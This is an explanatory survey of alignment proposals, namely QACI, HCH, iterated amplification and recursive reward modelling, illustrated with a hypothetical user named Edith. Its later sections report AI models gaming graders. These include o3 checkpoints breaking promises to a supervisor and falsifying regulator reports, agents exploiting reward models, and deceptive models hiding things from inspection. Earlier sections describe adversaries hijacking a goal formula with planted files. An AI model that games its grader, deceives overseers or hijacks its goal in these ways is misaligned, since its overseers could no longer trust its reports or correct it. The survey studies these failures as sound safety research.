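Suppose the AI only has to decide where Edith lives. She needs to score three options: moving to the care home, staying in her house, and staying in her house while paying to reserve a room.

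In session 1, Edith opens the file, reads "what should the utility function be?" and realises that this is not the real day. She lists what matters to her, including how long she lives, who decides when she eats, and how much her daughter has to worry. By evening she still can't weigh these against each other, so she saves the answer QACI("This is session 2. Here is my list. Find out how each option would affect each item.").

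**Session 2.** It is the same morning again. Edith remembers nothing of session 1 and has only the message. She telephones the care home and her doctor, fills in a table, and notices that most of the entries depend on whether her memory fails. She saves QACI("This is session 3. Here are my list and my table. Choose scores that allow for my memory failing.").

**Session 3.** It is the same morning again. Edith reads the list and the table and thinks about them all day. She gives 0.9 to staying with a room in reserve, 0.7 to moving and 0.6 to staying without one. Her answer doesn't refer to a further session, so the chain ends.

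The AI's goal is the value of the first answer. That equals the value of the second answer, which equals the scores from session 3. The Edith of session 1 never learns those scores.

The user decides when to stop. In the dialogue, she marks a finished answer by starting it with a phrase such as "okay, i'm done for sure". She can also ask for several chains of sessions, for instance fifty that start from different prompts, and a last session that reads all the results. Her expressions may include calculations far too long for any real computer, and the result goes into the next question file. This gives her much of the power that H's unlimited computer gave it, but she has her own kitchen and telephone and doesn't have to build a society from nothing. One reader thought the scheme was only a minor variation on HCH, the tree of simulated humans.

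### A random file as an address

The AI uses the two files to determine which thing in the world is Edith, as one might use coordinates, and not to learn what she is like. Once it has found her, it can learn about her in any way available, such as talking to her or scanning her brain. Leake explained this to a commenter who had taken the files for a training example. The commenter thought a single question and answer was far too little to learn a person from, and that random data would reveal almost nothing about how her brain responds to real questions.

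Random data make a good address because they are very unlikely to occur twice. A gigabyte is 8 billion bits, so there are more than 10^2,400,000,000 possible files of that size, and the chance that a given one occurs elsewhere by coincidence is negligible. Edith's name or a photograph of her kitchen would be a poor address by comparison.

Unlike "Edith", a string of bits also has an exact mathematical description. Orthogonal wants this because, according to its account of its strategy, an AI that keeps learning may reorganise its concepts, and a goal that depends on a human concept could then lose its meaning. When a commenter suggested first trying QACI on an apparently easier task, such as making an AI produce as many diamonds as possible, the reply was that diamonds are harder. Somebody would need a definition of a diamond that would remain valid after any discovery about physics, while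 a file is the same sequence of ones and zeros whatever it turns out to be made of.

Another commenter there objected that moral judgement relies on fuzzy recognition, which no simple formula can capture. This is a good reason not to write Edith's morality as a formula, but QACI's formula only describes how to find her. She can use fuzzy judgement during the sessions. The objection still applies to the last session, where she has to state her conclusion formally.

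### The formula

In 2023, Leake and Julia Persson, a colleague at Orthogonal, formalized the scheme mathematically in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. Their version scores the AI's possible actions instead of whole worlds, because they saw no benefit in requiring a utility function over worlds. The AI produces one action and halts, though that action may be to launch a better AI. In the comments on Orthogonal's strategy, a member of the group added that scoring actions should let a weaker AI do something modest, such as write advice for people to read.

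Without some of its technical settings, and with plain averaging to combine the results, the formula is:

Score(a) = Σ P(α) × Loc(α, q)(γ) × N(α, γ)(u) × u(a)

The sign Σ means adding up the product for every combination of α, γ and u. The symbols stand for the following:

- a is an action the AI could take.
- α is a possible universe, given by its starting state and the laws that carry it forward. P(α) is the weight of that universe.
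- q is the real question file.
- γ is a way of locating q in the universe α. It is a function: γ(q) is the world as it was, and γ(q′) is the same world with another file q′ in place of q.
- Loc(α, q)(γ) is the weight of that location, which is high if γ is a simple and natural way to find q.
- u is a function that gives each action a number from 0 to 1, and u(a) is its number for action a.
- N(α, γ)(u) is the share of the located answers that work out to u, when the replacement file asks for a good scoring of actions.

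The locating function Loc relies on two programs, f and g. Program f takes a complete state of the world, ω, and splits it into the file and everything else, which Leake and Persson call τ. Program g reconstructs a world from τ and any file of the same length. The dialogue illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. If the file is 1011, f might read it from four neighbouring cells, and τ would be the rest of the grid. To replace the file with 0010, g writes 0010 into those four cells and leaves τ unchanged. For every possible replacement, applying f to the altered grid must give back the new file and the same τ.

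Each such pair of programs contributes this much to the weight of a location:

K(f, g) × δ(ω) × the average over all files q′ of S(ω, ω′) ÷ R

K(f, g) is larger when the two programs are simple, and δ(ω) is larger when ω comes soon after the starting point of the search. The altered world ω′ is g(q′, τ). S measures how much history the two worlds share, and R is the time the programs take to run on the altered file and world.

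The simplicity term gives almost no weight to a program that carries its own copy of q. Such a program could output the file's location in any stone, but it would need billions of bits to store the copy. The shared past is meant to keep the altered world close to the real one. *QACI*, an earlier note on the problem of locating files, suggests that a quantum source of randomness might make the replacement natural. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, there are branches where the source produced a different file, and γ could pick out the right one.

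Finding the answer takes one more device, because nobody knows in advance what it contains. A search for whatever text is easiest to find after the question would come back with something trivial, since short strings are everywhere. Leake and Persson therefore have the answer carry a signature:

Sign(π, q′) = hash(π, q′) followed by π

Here π is the text of the answer, and the hash is computed from the question and answer together. Without this cryptography, the formula couldn't tell Edith's answer from noise, though a commenter on the formal version saw no purpose in it. For each possible π, the formula uses Loc again to search the futures of γ(q′) for the signed text. It then keeps the answers that evaluate to a valid scoring function and divides their weights by the total, which gives N. This division avoids penalizing the location where a long chain began if the chain ends in an answer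 that is hard to find.

The hash has to be too hard for the AI to compute but easy enough for people to compute. Leake and Persson suggest using one that needs a quantum computer and limiting the AI to ordinary computers. They list the requirements for the hash but don't supply a function that meets them.

### Files found in the wrong place

The weights for real universes would be tiny, but invented weights show how the formula behaves. Suppose it finds the question file in two places. One is Edith's computer, which has a location weight of 0.08 in a universe with P(α) = 0.5, for a combined weight of 0.04. The other is a mistake, which has a location weight of 0.05 in a universe with P(α) = 0.2, for a combined weight of 0.01.

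If the mistaken location produces a meaningless scoring function, that function might give 0.5 to keeping a room in reserve and 0.6 to moving. Keeping the room in reserve then scores 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.041, and moving scores 0.04 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.034, so Edith still gets what she wanted. Leake calls this a naive mislocation, and hopes the right answers will outweigh the noise from many such errors.

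Suppose somebody has planted the second file to control the AI. They choose the scores, giving 0 to the reserved room and 1 to moving. The totals become 0.036 for the reserved room and 0.038 for moving, so Edith has to move, although four-fifths of the weight is still on her own computer. Leake worries much more about these adversarial mislocations. An alien civilisation might fill its part of the universe with copies of the file and answers of its own. The AI that Edith launches might later do the same to make its job easier.

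Several parts of the formula are meant to prevent this. Loc takes the earliest match, which favours the real Edith over anyone who makes copies afterwards. The full version also uses two large reference files, one from before the question and one from after it but before the AI's launch. They could include a copy of Wikipedia, the AI's own code and an explanation of the scheme. The formula has to find the question after the first file, and counts only cases where the second file fits better after the question than before it. Leake also considers replacing the average with Rose, a bargaining rule meant to stop anyone gaining from threats.

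An earlier attempt, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, caps the size of the number any single answer can contribute. It also considers asking the user to compare two actions, since a meaningful preference should stay the same when the actions swap places, while noise should tend to cancel out. Neither measure would stop an adversary who gives consistent answers within the permitted range.

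Leake doesn't claim to have solved the problem. If every outcome of a quantum process occurs in some branch of the universe, aliens could generate every possible file and be sure of producing Edith's. In the dialogue, Leake asks for help from someone who knows more physics to work out whether this would let the aliens capture the location.

### What else would be true if the file were different

A critic in the discussion of the scheme asked whether counterfactuals are well enough defined for it to rely on them so heavily. The AI has to consider worlds in which a random generator produces a letter from Edith to herself, and then worlds in which it produces a letter that refers to the first one. Such letters are so unlikely to appear by chance that tampering would be a much better explanation. So it is unclear whether, in a world where the file contains such a letter, somebody has tampered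 with the generator or everything else is just as it was.

The formula does give an answer, since γ swaps the file and keeps τ. Leake therefore replied that the counterfactuals may be wrongly defined but can't be under-defined. The critic said the worry was that the mathematics itself might be bad. The critic would rather have the AI remain uncertain about how to reason counterfactually, and be guided by how people would want it to reason. Leake thought the scheme needed only accuracy. The critic's suggestion is attractive, but the AI would need some way to learn what people want. In QACI it learns this from the counterfactual sessions, so some first definition of a counterfactual has to be good enough to begin with.

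Edith faces a version of the same puzzle, because a readable question file tells her that she is in a hypothetical session. This might frighten her or change what she cares about, and Christiano worried that H would react in the same way. Leake's dialogue argues that someone who understood the situation would do the task, because she would see that her own world matters less than the real one her answer affects. Leake claims to be such a person, which may be true, but requiring this considerably narrows the choice of user.

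### Accidents and bad ideas

Unlikely events have many chances to happen in a long chain. One reader imagined that, millions of sessions in, a truck hits the user while she is out for a walk, so she never answers. In another session she drops a coffee cup on the keyboard, and the AI treats the resulting gibberish as mathematics.

Leake's remedy is to stop relying on single sessions after the first few. Each step would put 1,000 slight variants of the question to 1,000 Ediths, and a program would discard missing or garbled answers before passing on the rest. The formal version also helps because it provides a range of possible answers with their weights, so the next step can skip any that aren't valid mathematics. The range also covers many possible futures of the same morning, and Edith avoids the truck in nearly all of them.

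This works for accidents that strike the 1,000 Ediths separately. It is much less useful against an idea that appeals to all of them, because they are the same woman on the same day. Suppose one Edith becomes wrongly convinced that her daughter wants the house, and writes a persuasive note about it. The others are likely to find the note persuasive for the same reasons, and will put it in their own messages. After a few rounds, nearly every session starts with it, and a program that removes garbled text won't remove it because it is well written. Leake admitted having no answer to weird ideas taking over the sessions, except that this seemed unlikely enough for the plan to remain promising.

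Some sessions could also contain a hostile AI. Each session includes the rest of the world, and small differences between sessions can grow, so in one of them somebody else might launch an AI built to maximise paperclips. If this AI infers that it is in a hypothetical session, it can break into Edith's computer and write the answer. Consulting 1,000 Ediths offers little protection if it can break into their computers too. Leake could only hope that nobody would launch such an AI during the interval, and the later dialogue lists the problem as unsolved. The danger depends on the date of the real session, since every other session replays that day, including the AI projects then under way. The notes could add to the danger, because a user who spends thousands of sessions on AI research may eventually send herself instructions for building something dangerous.

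### A new start every morning

Because Edith forgets everything between sessions, her only memory is the question file. The file can't grow, since a replacement must be the same length as the original. One commenter doubted that she would ever solve the problem under these conditions. Another replied that a gigabyte holds about a billion letters, and more with compression.

Reading is a bigger problem than storage. A billion letters and spaces make roughly 170 million English words, which would take Edith more than a year to read at 250 words a minute without sleeping. She could read about 150,000 words in a ten-hour day if she did nothing else. The file can contain software as well as text, so in earlier sessions she could build a search engine or a program that picks out the notes she needs, though she would later have to trust a tool she doesn't remember making.

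A longer session would relieve the pressure. The session lasted a day in the first version of QACI, while the dialogue assumes about a week. A reader also considered giving the job to the whole community of alignment researchers for six months. The reader thought this would be more likely to succeed than one person working for a few hours, but would make other problems worse, because six months leaves much more time for someone to launch a hostile AI.

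The same reader asked what happens to the simulated people when their sessions end. If the AI only makes rough guesses about Edith, there may be no simulated person to harm, but a detailed simulation might be a person with interests of her own. Leake answered that the AI could save these people and let them live in the good future they helped create, or recreate them later, since the calculation always runs the same way. As a user, Leake would probably accept the deaths in exchange for a better chance of saving the world.

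### What became of the work

QACI supplies a goal, but somebody still has to build an AI that pursues it. A commenter called this the really difficult part, since nobody knew how to do it. Leake responded by asking what the commenter would do with such an AI. That is a fair defence of working on the goal, but the scheme still depends on an invention that may never arrive in the required form. A reader of the dialogue added that the AI would probably have to be strongly superintelligent before the scheme worked at all, and preferred designs whose abilities people can increase gradually. The option of producing written advice only partly answers this objection, because even a modest AI would have to make sensible guesses about a very abstract formula.

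The work never attracted many people. A commenter on Orthogonal's founding announcement was sad to see so little engagement with its research. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) has an entry for QACI that lists Leake and Persson as the named researchers, an estimated one to ten full-time staff, and $55,000 in publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024. The reviewers found no critiques, although readers had raised most of the objections above in comments on Leake's posts. The following year's review, by Arb Research, has no entry for QACI among its theoretical research programmes. Its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry, so the omission alone is weak evidence.

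There is no sign of new work on QACI from 2025 or 2026. In March 2026, Leake's profile still listed Leake as head of research at Orthogonal. A month later, the posts by carado, Leake's name on the forum LessWrong, included nothing on QACI more recent than the 2023 formula. *Epistemic states as a potential benign prior*, the one output the 2024 review lists, concerns the weights an AI gives to possible worlds before it looks at the evidence. In QACI these weights are the P(α). If they favour universes where somebody is forging files, the formula may never find Edith. Leake opens the post by calling malignancy in such weights a "strong crux" of designing a goal for an AI.

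## Trees of simulated humans and the models trained to imitate them

In QACI, Edith can end her day by passing the question on, but she never sees her later sessions' answers. In a scheme that Christiano described in 2016, she sends smaller questions to copies of herself and reads their answers before answering the original question. Each copy can do the same, so she and her copies form a tree with Edith at the top. Christiano calls this HCH, for "humans consulting HCH", a recursive acronym that Yudkowsky suggested.

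Nobody can run HCH, but a model can learn to approximate it from answers a person gives with assistance, much as Christiano's Arbital essay on considered judgement describes.

### The definition of HCH

Let H be the simulated human and q a question. Then:

HCH(q) = H's answer to q, when H can consult a machine that answers any question q′ with HCH(q′)

This definition refers to itself. A reader of Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) thought that many different sets of answers probably satisfy it, some of them weird. Limiting the depth of the tree removes the self-reference. HCH₀(q) is H's answer without help, and HCHₙ₊₁(q) is H's answer with access to HCHₙ.

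Such trees grow quickly. If everyone above the bottom level asks ten questions, HCH₄ contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 people, each of whom might work for only an hour. Christiano hoped that the result would resemble the judgement of one person who had thought for a very long time. He also saw that the more guarded H is about what to ask and what to believe, the more likely the tree is to reflect H's interests, but the less it can do.

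### From answers to a utility function

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, illustrate the approach with a comparison of two designs for a public transport system. A model that imitated people's snap judgements might choose badly, and a model that learned from long-term results would wait ten years for each new example. Suppose a town asks the simulated Edith to choose between a tram line and a network of express buses. A small tree, adapted from the paper's much longer one, might contain these questions:

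- Which design is better?
  - How useful would each design be?
    - Which passengers would each design serve badly?
    - How often would each design be out of service?
  - What would each design cost in total?
    - What did similar projects cost to build?
    - How should we weigh costs now against costs later?
  - What could go wrong with each design?

Eight copies of Edith work on this tree. The one who looks into passengers finds that the tram misses the hospital. The one above her combines this with the answer about breakdowns, and reports that the tram is more reliable but would leave patients with a long walk. The Edith at the top also learns that the tram costs more and that building it would close the high street for a year, and she chooses the buses.

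Another person could read the same three replies and choose the tram. Christiano and his co-authors note that combining the answers requires value judgements, such as which risks are acceptable. Some of the smaller questions also involve values. For example, how to weigh costs now against costs later depends partly on how much Edith cares about the people who will pay later.

To turn the tree into a utility function, the designers can ask it for a number:

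U(o) = HCH("How good is outcome o, on a scale from 0 to 1?")

Comparisons can serve the same purpose if some of them involve chance. Suppose the buses score 1 and building nothing scores 0. If the tree is indifferent between a guaranteed tram and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the buses and a 30 per cent chance of nothing, the tram scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. An AI can use these scores for decisions the tree never considered. If the council is only 60 per cent likely to fund the buses, and the town gets nothing otherwise, the bus plan scores 0.6 and the AI should choose the guaranteed tram.

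A separate tree answers each comparison, though, and the definition does not guarantee that the answers are consistent. The scheme also assumes that people can split hard questions into useful parts, an assumption the research organisation Ought set out to test.

### How trees differ from chains

A chain of sessions is a very narrow tree. If each Edith sends a single question with all her notes and then copies out the reply, HCH behaves much like QACI. That may be why one reader saw little difference between the two schemes. But in a wider tree, the work and the mistakes occur in different places than they do in a chain.

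Each Edith in a chain can read everything her predecessor chose to pass on, but an Edith in a tree sees only the question she was sent and the replies to her own questions. The Edith who studies breakdowns may not know that the town is choosing a design. This keeps her job small but makes it harder for her to tell which details matter.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, when they had a language model summarise books in pieces. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for a character's hand. The model saw only that passage and reported a proposal of marriage, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request was for a dance. A reader further up the tree would have seen a clear sentence about marriage and had no reason to doubt it.

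A chain of 11,111 one-hour sessions takes more than 15 months, even without breaks, because each session relies on the notes from the one before. In a tree, copies on the same level can work simultaneously. A chain is better suited to thinking that has to build up slowly, such as learning a new subject, while a tree works well when the parts of a question are mostly independent.

The Edith at the top of a tree makes the final decision, although she has seen the least detail. In a chain, the last Edith decides, and she has inherited the earlier Ediths' framing of the question. A mistaken note in a chain can reach every later session, whereas a mistaken reply in a tree is passed only upwards, towards the Ediths who asked for it. If an Edith in a tree asks a misleading question, everyone below her may answer it accurately without noticing that it was the wrong question.

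Suppose the first person asks three questions, and each person who answers one asks three more, which makes 13 people. If each is right 98 per cent of the time, their mistakes are independent, and the final answer is right only if all of them are, it will be right 0.98^13, or about 77 per cent, of the time. A chain of 13 people has the same odds under these assumptions. Checking the work can improve either arrangement, for example by asking for the same fact in two ways. But every checker is also Edith, so they share her blind spots, as the 1,000 Ediths in QACI do.

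Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, argues for trusting the tree because it consists entirely of people whom the designers can choose and instruct. Hubinger concedes that these people might still follow a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose.

### Training a model to imitate the tree

Nobody has an exact simulation of Edith, let alone 11,111 of them, so the training method starts with the real Edith and an ordinary machine-learning model, X. Christiano and his co-authors call the method iterated amplification. They write Amplify^H(X) for the human H and several copies of X working together on a question.

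1. **Start from imitation.** Edith answers simple questions on her own, and X learns to reproduce her answers.
2. **Amplify.** The system draws a question Q. Edith puts a sub-question to X, reads the answer, and may then ask more, up to a fixed number. She writes her own answer, A.
3. **Distil.** X learns to produce A as soon as it receives Q, without asking any sub-questions.
4. **Repeat.** Edith goes back to step 2 with the improved X.

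In the 2018 version, the first step needs no special handling. X begins by answering at random, so Edith has to rely on her own knowledge. X learns the easy answers first, which helps Edith answer slightly harder questions, and X then learns those answers too.

If the copying were perfect, X would match HCH₀ after the first step, HCH₁ after one round of amplification and HCH₄ after four. It would then give the answer that 11,111 Ediths would have reached, in a single step. The real Edith would never see a tree that large, because each round adds only one level. Hubinger notes that reaching full HCH this way would take infinite data, model size and training time.

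Even four rounds could exhaust Edith, so the 2018 method trains a second model, H′, to imitate which sub-questions she asks and how she combines the answers. H′ then generates most of the training data. Edith still has to supply some new examples, because X's answers change as it improves and H′ has to predict how she would respond to them.

The result differs from a prediction of HCH. For a predictor P, Christiano defines HCHᴾ as P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. That person gets help from an imperfect machine, so P's errors enter at every level. A direct prediction of HCH would usually be better, but nobody has real HCH answers to train on.

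Amplification does not have to be efficient. If ten copies of X working with Edith do only 10 per cent better than one copy alone, X still has something to learn from. In iterated amplification, this gain comes from Edith's choice of sub-questions and the way she puts the answers together. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) shows that if a model repeatedly trains on samples of its own answers, with no step that improves them, its parameters form a martingale, which means that their expected value after the next step equals their present value. Such a model may drift towards trams or buses by chance, but the training does not tend to improve its answers.

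### The 2018 experiments

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, all then at OpenAI, tried the method on five artificial tasks. To see whether the training loop worked at all, they used a short hand-written program as H instead of a human. The program split each question into parts.

One task used a permutation σ, a rule that sends each of up to 64 items to another. The model had to find σ^k(x), the item reached by applying the rule k times to x. To find σ^13(x), H first asks X for σ^6(x) and gets y. H then asks X for σ^6(y) and gets z. Finally, H looks up σ(z), a lookup that always gives the right result. X learns to give that result directly as the answer to σ^13(x). Nobody gives X the correct answer, so if X is wrong about σ^6, the answer it learns for σ^13 will probably be wrong too.

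In the other tasks, the model had to:

- work out the value of a variable from a list of up to 64 definitions that refer to one another;
- add up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern;
- find the shortest distance between two points in a network;
- find the label belonging to a group of connected points.

The tasks started at size 8 and grew towards 64. The researchers increased the difficulty whenever X could predict at least 85 per cent of the answers in its training data.

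They compared this with ordinary supervised learning, in which a model sees the correct answer to every training question. Iterated amplification solved all five tasks with modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. To learn how to split problems, it needed between 6,000 and 24,000 answers per task from H, a hand-written program, whereas supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples.

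The results show that such training can be stable even though X helps to produce its own training data. As the paper says, they provide no evidence that people can split up questions about transport or values. The tasks also had exact answers, so the researchers could measure whether X had gone wrong, a check nobody would have in the cases the method is meant for.

### Amplification with language models

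Three years later, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, applied part of the method to whole novels. They divided each book into short passages with a fixed algorithm. A version of GPT-3 summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. The model learned from example summaries written by people and from their comparisons of pairs of its attempts. People could judge a summary of summaries quickly because they only had to read the text it summarised. Collecting the same feedback on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

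For the final test, people read the 40 most popular books of 2020 and rated summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15 per cent got a 5. Some human summaries got the same scores, but the model's average was far below the human average, and many of its summaries read like lists of events.

The whole-book summaries also scored lower than the individual steps, because errors built up on the way to the top. Training on the full tree did not help. A model trained only on the first small branch did about as well, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. One model wrote the summaries at every level, but the team left out distillation, which would have meant training a model to summarize a whole book in one step. Such a model would have to read the entire book at once, and GPT-3 could read only 2,048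 tokens (pieces of words) at a time.

More recent systems use models everywhere HCH uses people. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store a long text outside the model and let the model write programs that call copies of itself on parts of the text. In one task, the model had to compare nearly every pair of entries in a text of about 32,000 tokens. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 on its own, 58 with one level of calls and 76 with three. On questions about code, however, it scored 66 with two levels and 58 with three. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which reproduces the method, found that deeper recursion lowered accuracy. In one run, DeepSeek v3.2 spent more than 12 minutes printing its intermediate steps and never gave its answer in the required form.

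The copies in these systems are about as isolated as Edith's. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a call pauses the current work and starts a new context containing only the sub-question. If any call fails to return, the whole computation produces no answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the same design, in which the model reads only the context of the current call.

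Zhang and his co-authors also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 recorded runs in which a larger model had delegated work, and its scores rose by a median of 28 per cent. The training taught it to delegate better, whereas distillation in Christiano's sense would have taught it to answer without delegating.

In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) train one model to split tasks, solve the parts and evaluate the results. An external judge helps the model learn to write marking criteria. The model then scores its own work against those criteria and learns to solve tasks from the scores. The method beat strong recursive systems by an average of 5.4 points in one test environment and 13.1 in another.

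The company Deep Cogito also uses the name, and its *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) credits "Iterated Distillation and Amplification" for its models' abilities. According to VentureBeat's *New open source AI company Deep Cogito releases first models*, the model uses extra computing power to find better solutions and then trains on the improved reasoning, much as Google's AlphaGo learned from games against itself. The rules of Go determine the winner, so AlphaGo did not need anyone's opinion. Without Edith's involvement, the same procedure can improve a model's reasoning about trams, but it cannot determine whether she would accept a longer walk to the hospital.

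Wu and colleagues' experiment is the closest of these to the original idea because people's judgements guided every level, but a fixed algorithm still divided up the work. None of these systems tests whether the full loop could extract someone's considered values.

### Training assistants for the judge

Amplification asks Edith to write an answer for the model to copy. For some tasks, she would find it much easier to recognise good work than to produce it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, build on this difference. In reward modelling, a person rates a system's work, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the system learns to produce work that the reward model scores highly. Recursive reward modelling gives the person helpers who have learned in the same way:

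1. Edith rates the work of agent A₁ on a task she can judge without help, such as summarising a chapter.
2. A₁ helps her rate a harder task, and agent A₂ learns from those assisted ratings.
3. A₂ helps her to judge the work of A₃, and so on.

The paper's main example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. A person would take far too long to read every draft, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing the novel. The person combines the reports into a rating, and the author agent learns from it.

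The paper describes its method as a form of iterated amplification, but with a different last step. In the version above, X copies what Edith and her helpers wrote, so a perfect copy is only as good as their answer. A reward-trained agent searches for whatever they would rate most highly. It might design a better tram line than Edith could have thought of, even with help.

The agent might also find designs that look good only because nobody checked some aspect of them. If Edith and her helpers rate cost, speed and reliability but forget noise, the agent may make the trams louder to gain a little speed. Leike and colleagues therefore suggest that one agent could propose how to divide up the evaluation, and another could point out what the proposal leaves out. They leave open whether mistakes in one agent's training will lead to larger ones in the next.

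In an experiment with Atari games, researchers froze a learned reward model and trained a new agent against it. The predicted score rose while the real score collapsed. Continuing to collect human ratings during training can correct the loopholes the agent exploits, provided that people notice them. Another response is to search less hard, as quantilizers do by picking at random from the best fraction of a trusted set of options.

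The method also assumes that AI help makes people better judges. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind by asking people to check the facts in AI-written sentences. An AI fact-checker was more accurate than they were overall, but on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 69.3 per cent for people without help.

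Showing raters the fact-checker's search results and quotations raised their accuracy to 73.3 per cent. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they did better if the verdict was right but too often followed it if it was wrong, so they gained little overall. In a later round, when the raters were more experienced, the evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and the full output, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

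An assistant for Edith should therefore probably show her bus timetables and construction costs before it tells her which design to prefer. Jain and colleagues could detect over-reliance because they already had reliable labels for every sentence. If Edith defers too much to an assistant on a question about her own values, there may be no reliable label to check her answer against.

### Imperfect copies

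The 2018 experiments showed how errors can spread during distillation. Because X was trained to imitate Amplify^H′(X), it was always less accurate. Amplify^H′(X) was slightly less accurate on harder questions than X was on their easier subquestions, since it needed X to answer several of them correctly.

Suppose X is right 99 per cent of the time, every harder question needs two correct answers from the level below, and distillation adds no errors. Accuracy then falls to about 98 per cent at the next level, followed by 96, 92, 85 and 72. In the experiments, the lower levels kept improving, so the higher ones could recover. This works if the training answers at the lowest level are reliable. If X has learned from those answers that Edith does not care about hospital access, further rounds will repeat the mistake more consistently.

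The copy may also be accurate on one set of questions and unreliable on another, which is why Christiano's Arbital recipe draws its training questions from a forecast of what people will ask. Wu and colleagues met a related problem: each round of training changed the lower-level summaries, so the new model had to summarise text unlike anything in its training data. This was worst near the top of the tree. They found that more training at the bottom generally helped the level above, but did not measure the effect systematically.

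Distillation keeps Edith's conclusion but discards the tree that produced it, so even a copy that gives the right answers may reach them differently. Christiano and his co-authors regard this freedom as useful, because solving a problem as a whole can be much more efficient than working through its parts. But a well-organised tree does not guarantee well-organised reasoning in X. For example, the model might learn that Edith usually prefers the cheaper design, and so fail when the cheaper design is dangerous.

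### Models that learn to please the judge

A model can also give good answers because it has learned what its grader rewards, a tendency that Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the right thing, such a model looks exactly like one that has learned what its users or developers want. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), introduces a way to tell the two apart.

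They took two copies of the same model and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One set implied that the automatic grader preferred a certain style of computer code and that another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The second set reversed the two preferences. The documents described what each party wanted, but never showed an AI acting on it. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and measured:

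grader gap = rate of style f when the grader prefers f and the other party opposes it − rate of style f when those preferences are reversed

A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. It was important that the two preferences conflict, because if the documents had included only the grader's liking for double quotation marks, a model might have used them on the assumption that users liked them too.

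The main test used four checkpoints (saved stages) from a training run of OpenAI's o3. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew from early to late checkpoints. When two other authorities disagreed, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little.

A second test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, although it could not finish its task without it. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other said the reverse. The share of runs in which the model broke its promise was:

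| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint was the more honest of the two when the documents said honesty would be rewarded, so a test with an honest grader would have made it look safer. A similar pattern appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports for a regulator.

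The researchers also checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. In a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests, the average grader gap for one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original. The method was less reliable for a version trained to please users, which scored slightly in favour of the grader on three of four evaluations.

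*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives several reasons for caution. The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main evaluations. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways. The researchers tested several other explanations for the trend, including later checkpoints' greater ability to absorb the documents, but none accounted for it.

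These experiments are most relevant to recursive reward modelling, where every agent learns from a judge's ratings. An agent that helps Edith judge transport plans might learn to write reports she rates highly, and her ratings of the next agent would then depend on those reports. More varied training tasks may not solve this, because an agent that predicts her ratings correctly will do well on all of them.

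In the original form of amplification, the model only copies Edith's assisted answers, so it has the advantage of having no rating to raise. Hubinger warns that the model could still choose answers for their effects. It might give Edith simpler and less useful sub-answers because they make her easier to predict. Hubinger would like the model's only objective to be a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, and would have Edith inspect the model regularly with the help of an earlier version. Edith and that earlier version are together at least as capable as anything the model has learned to copy, but a deceptive model might still hide something from them.

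Hubinger also discusses including the inspection in training, so that the model learns both to match Edith's answers and to lower her estimate of how dangerous it is. This could remove harmful behaviour before it becomes established, but it also rewards the model for seeming safe to Edith, whether or not it is.

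## Refining the judge along with the answers

In amplification and recursive reward modelling, Edith gets more help each round, but the designers decide in advance how a model should learn from what she says. If that rule is wrong, giving Edith more help will not correct it. In 2020, Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, proposed a scheme in which the rule improves too. People supply a first way of judging AI systems, the systems that do well under it propose a better one, and the process repeats. To limit the damage from a faulty rule, each round uses a quantilizer instead of always choosing the highest-scoring system.

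### Feedback that may be wrong at every level

In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Demski wants to refine the judge along with the answers because nobody can completely trust any single piece of feedback. Teachers make mistakes, dictionaries contain spelling errors, and a person's ratings may be less reliable just before lunch. Words can also mislead. "Weird" can mean unusual or bad, and someone who says she doesn't understand a plan may mean that she doesn't approve of it.

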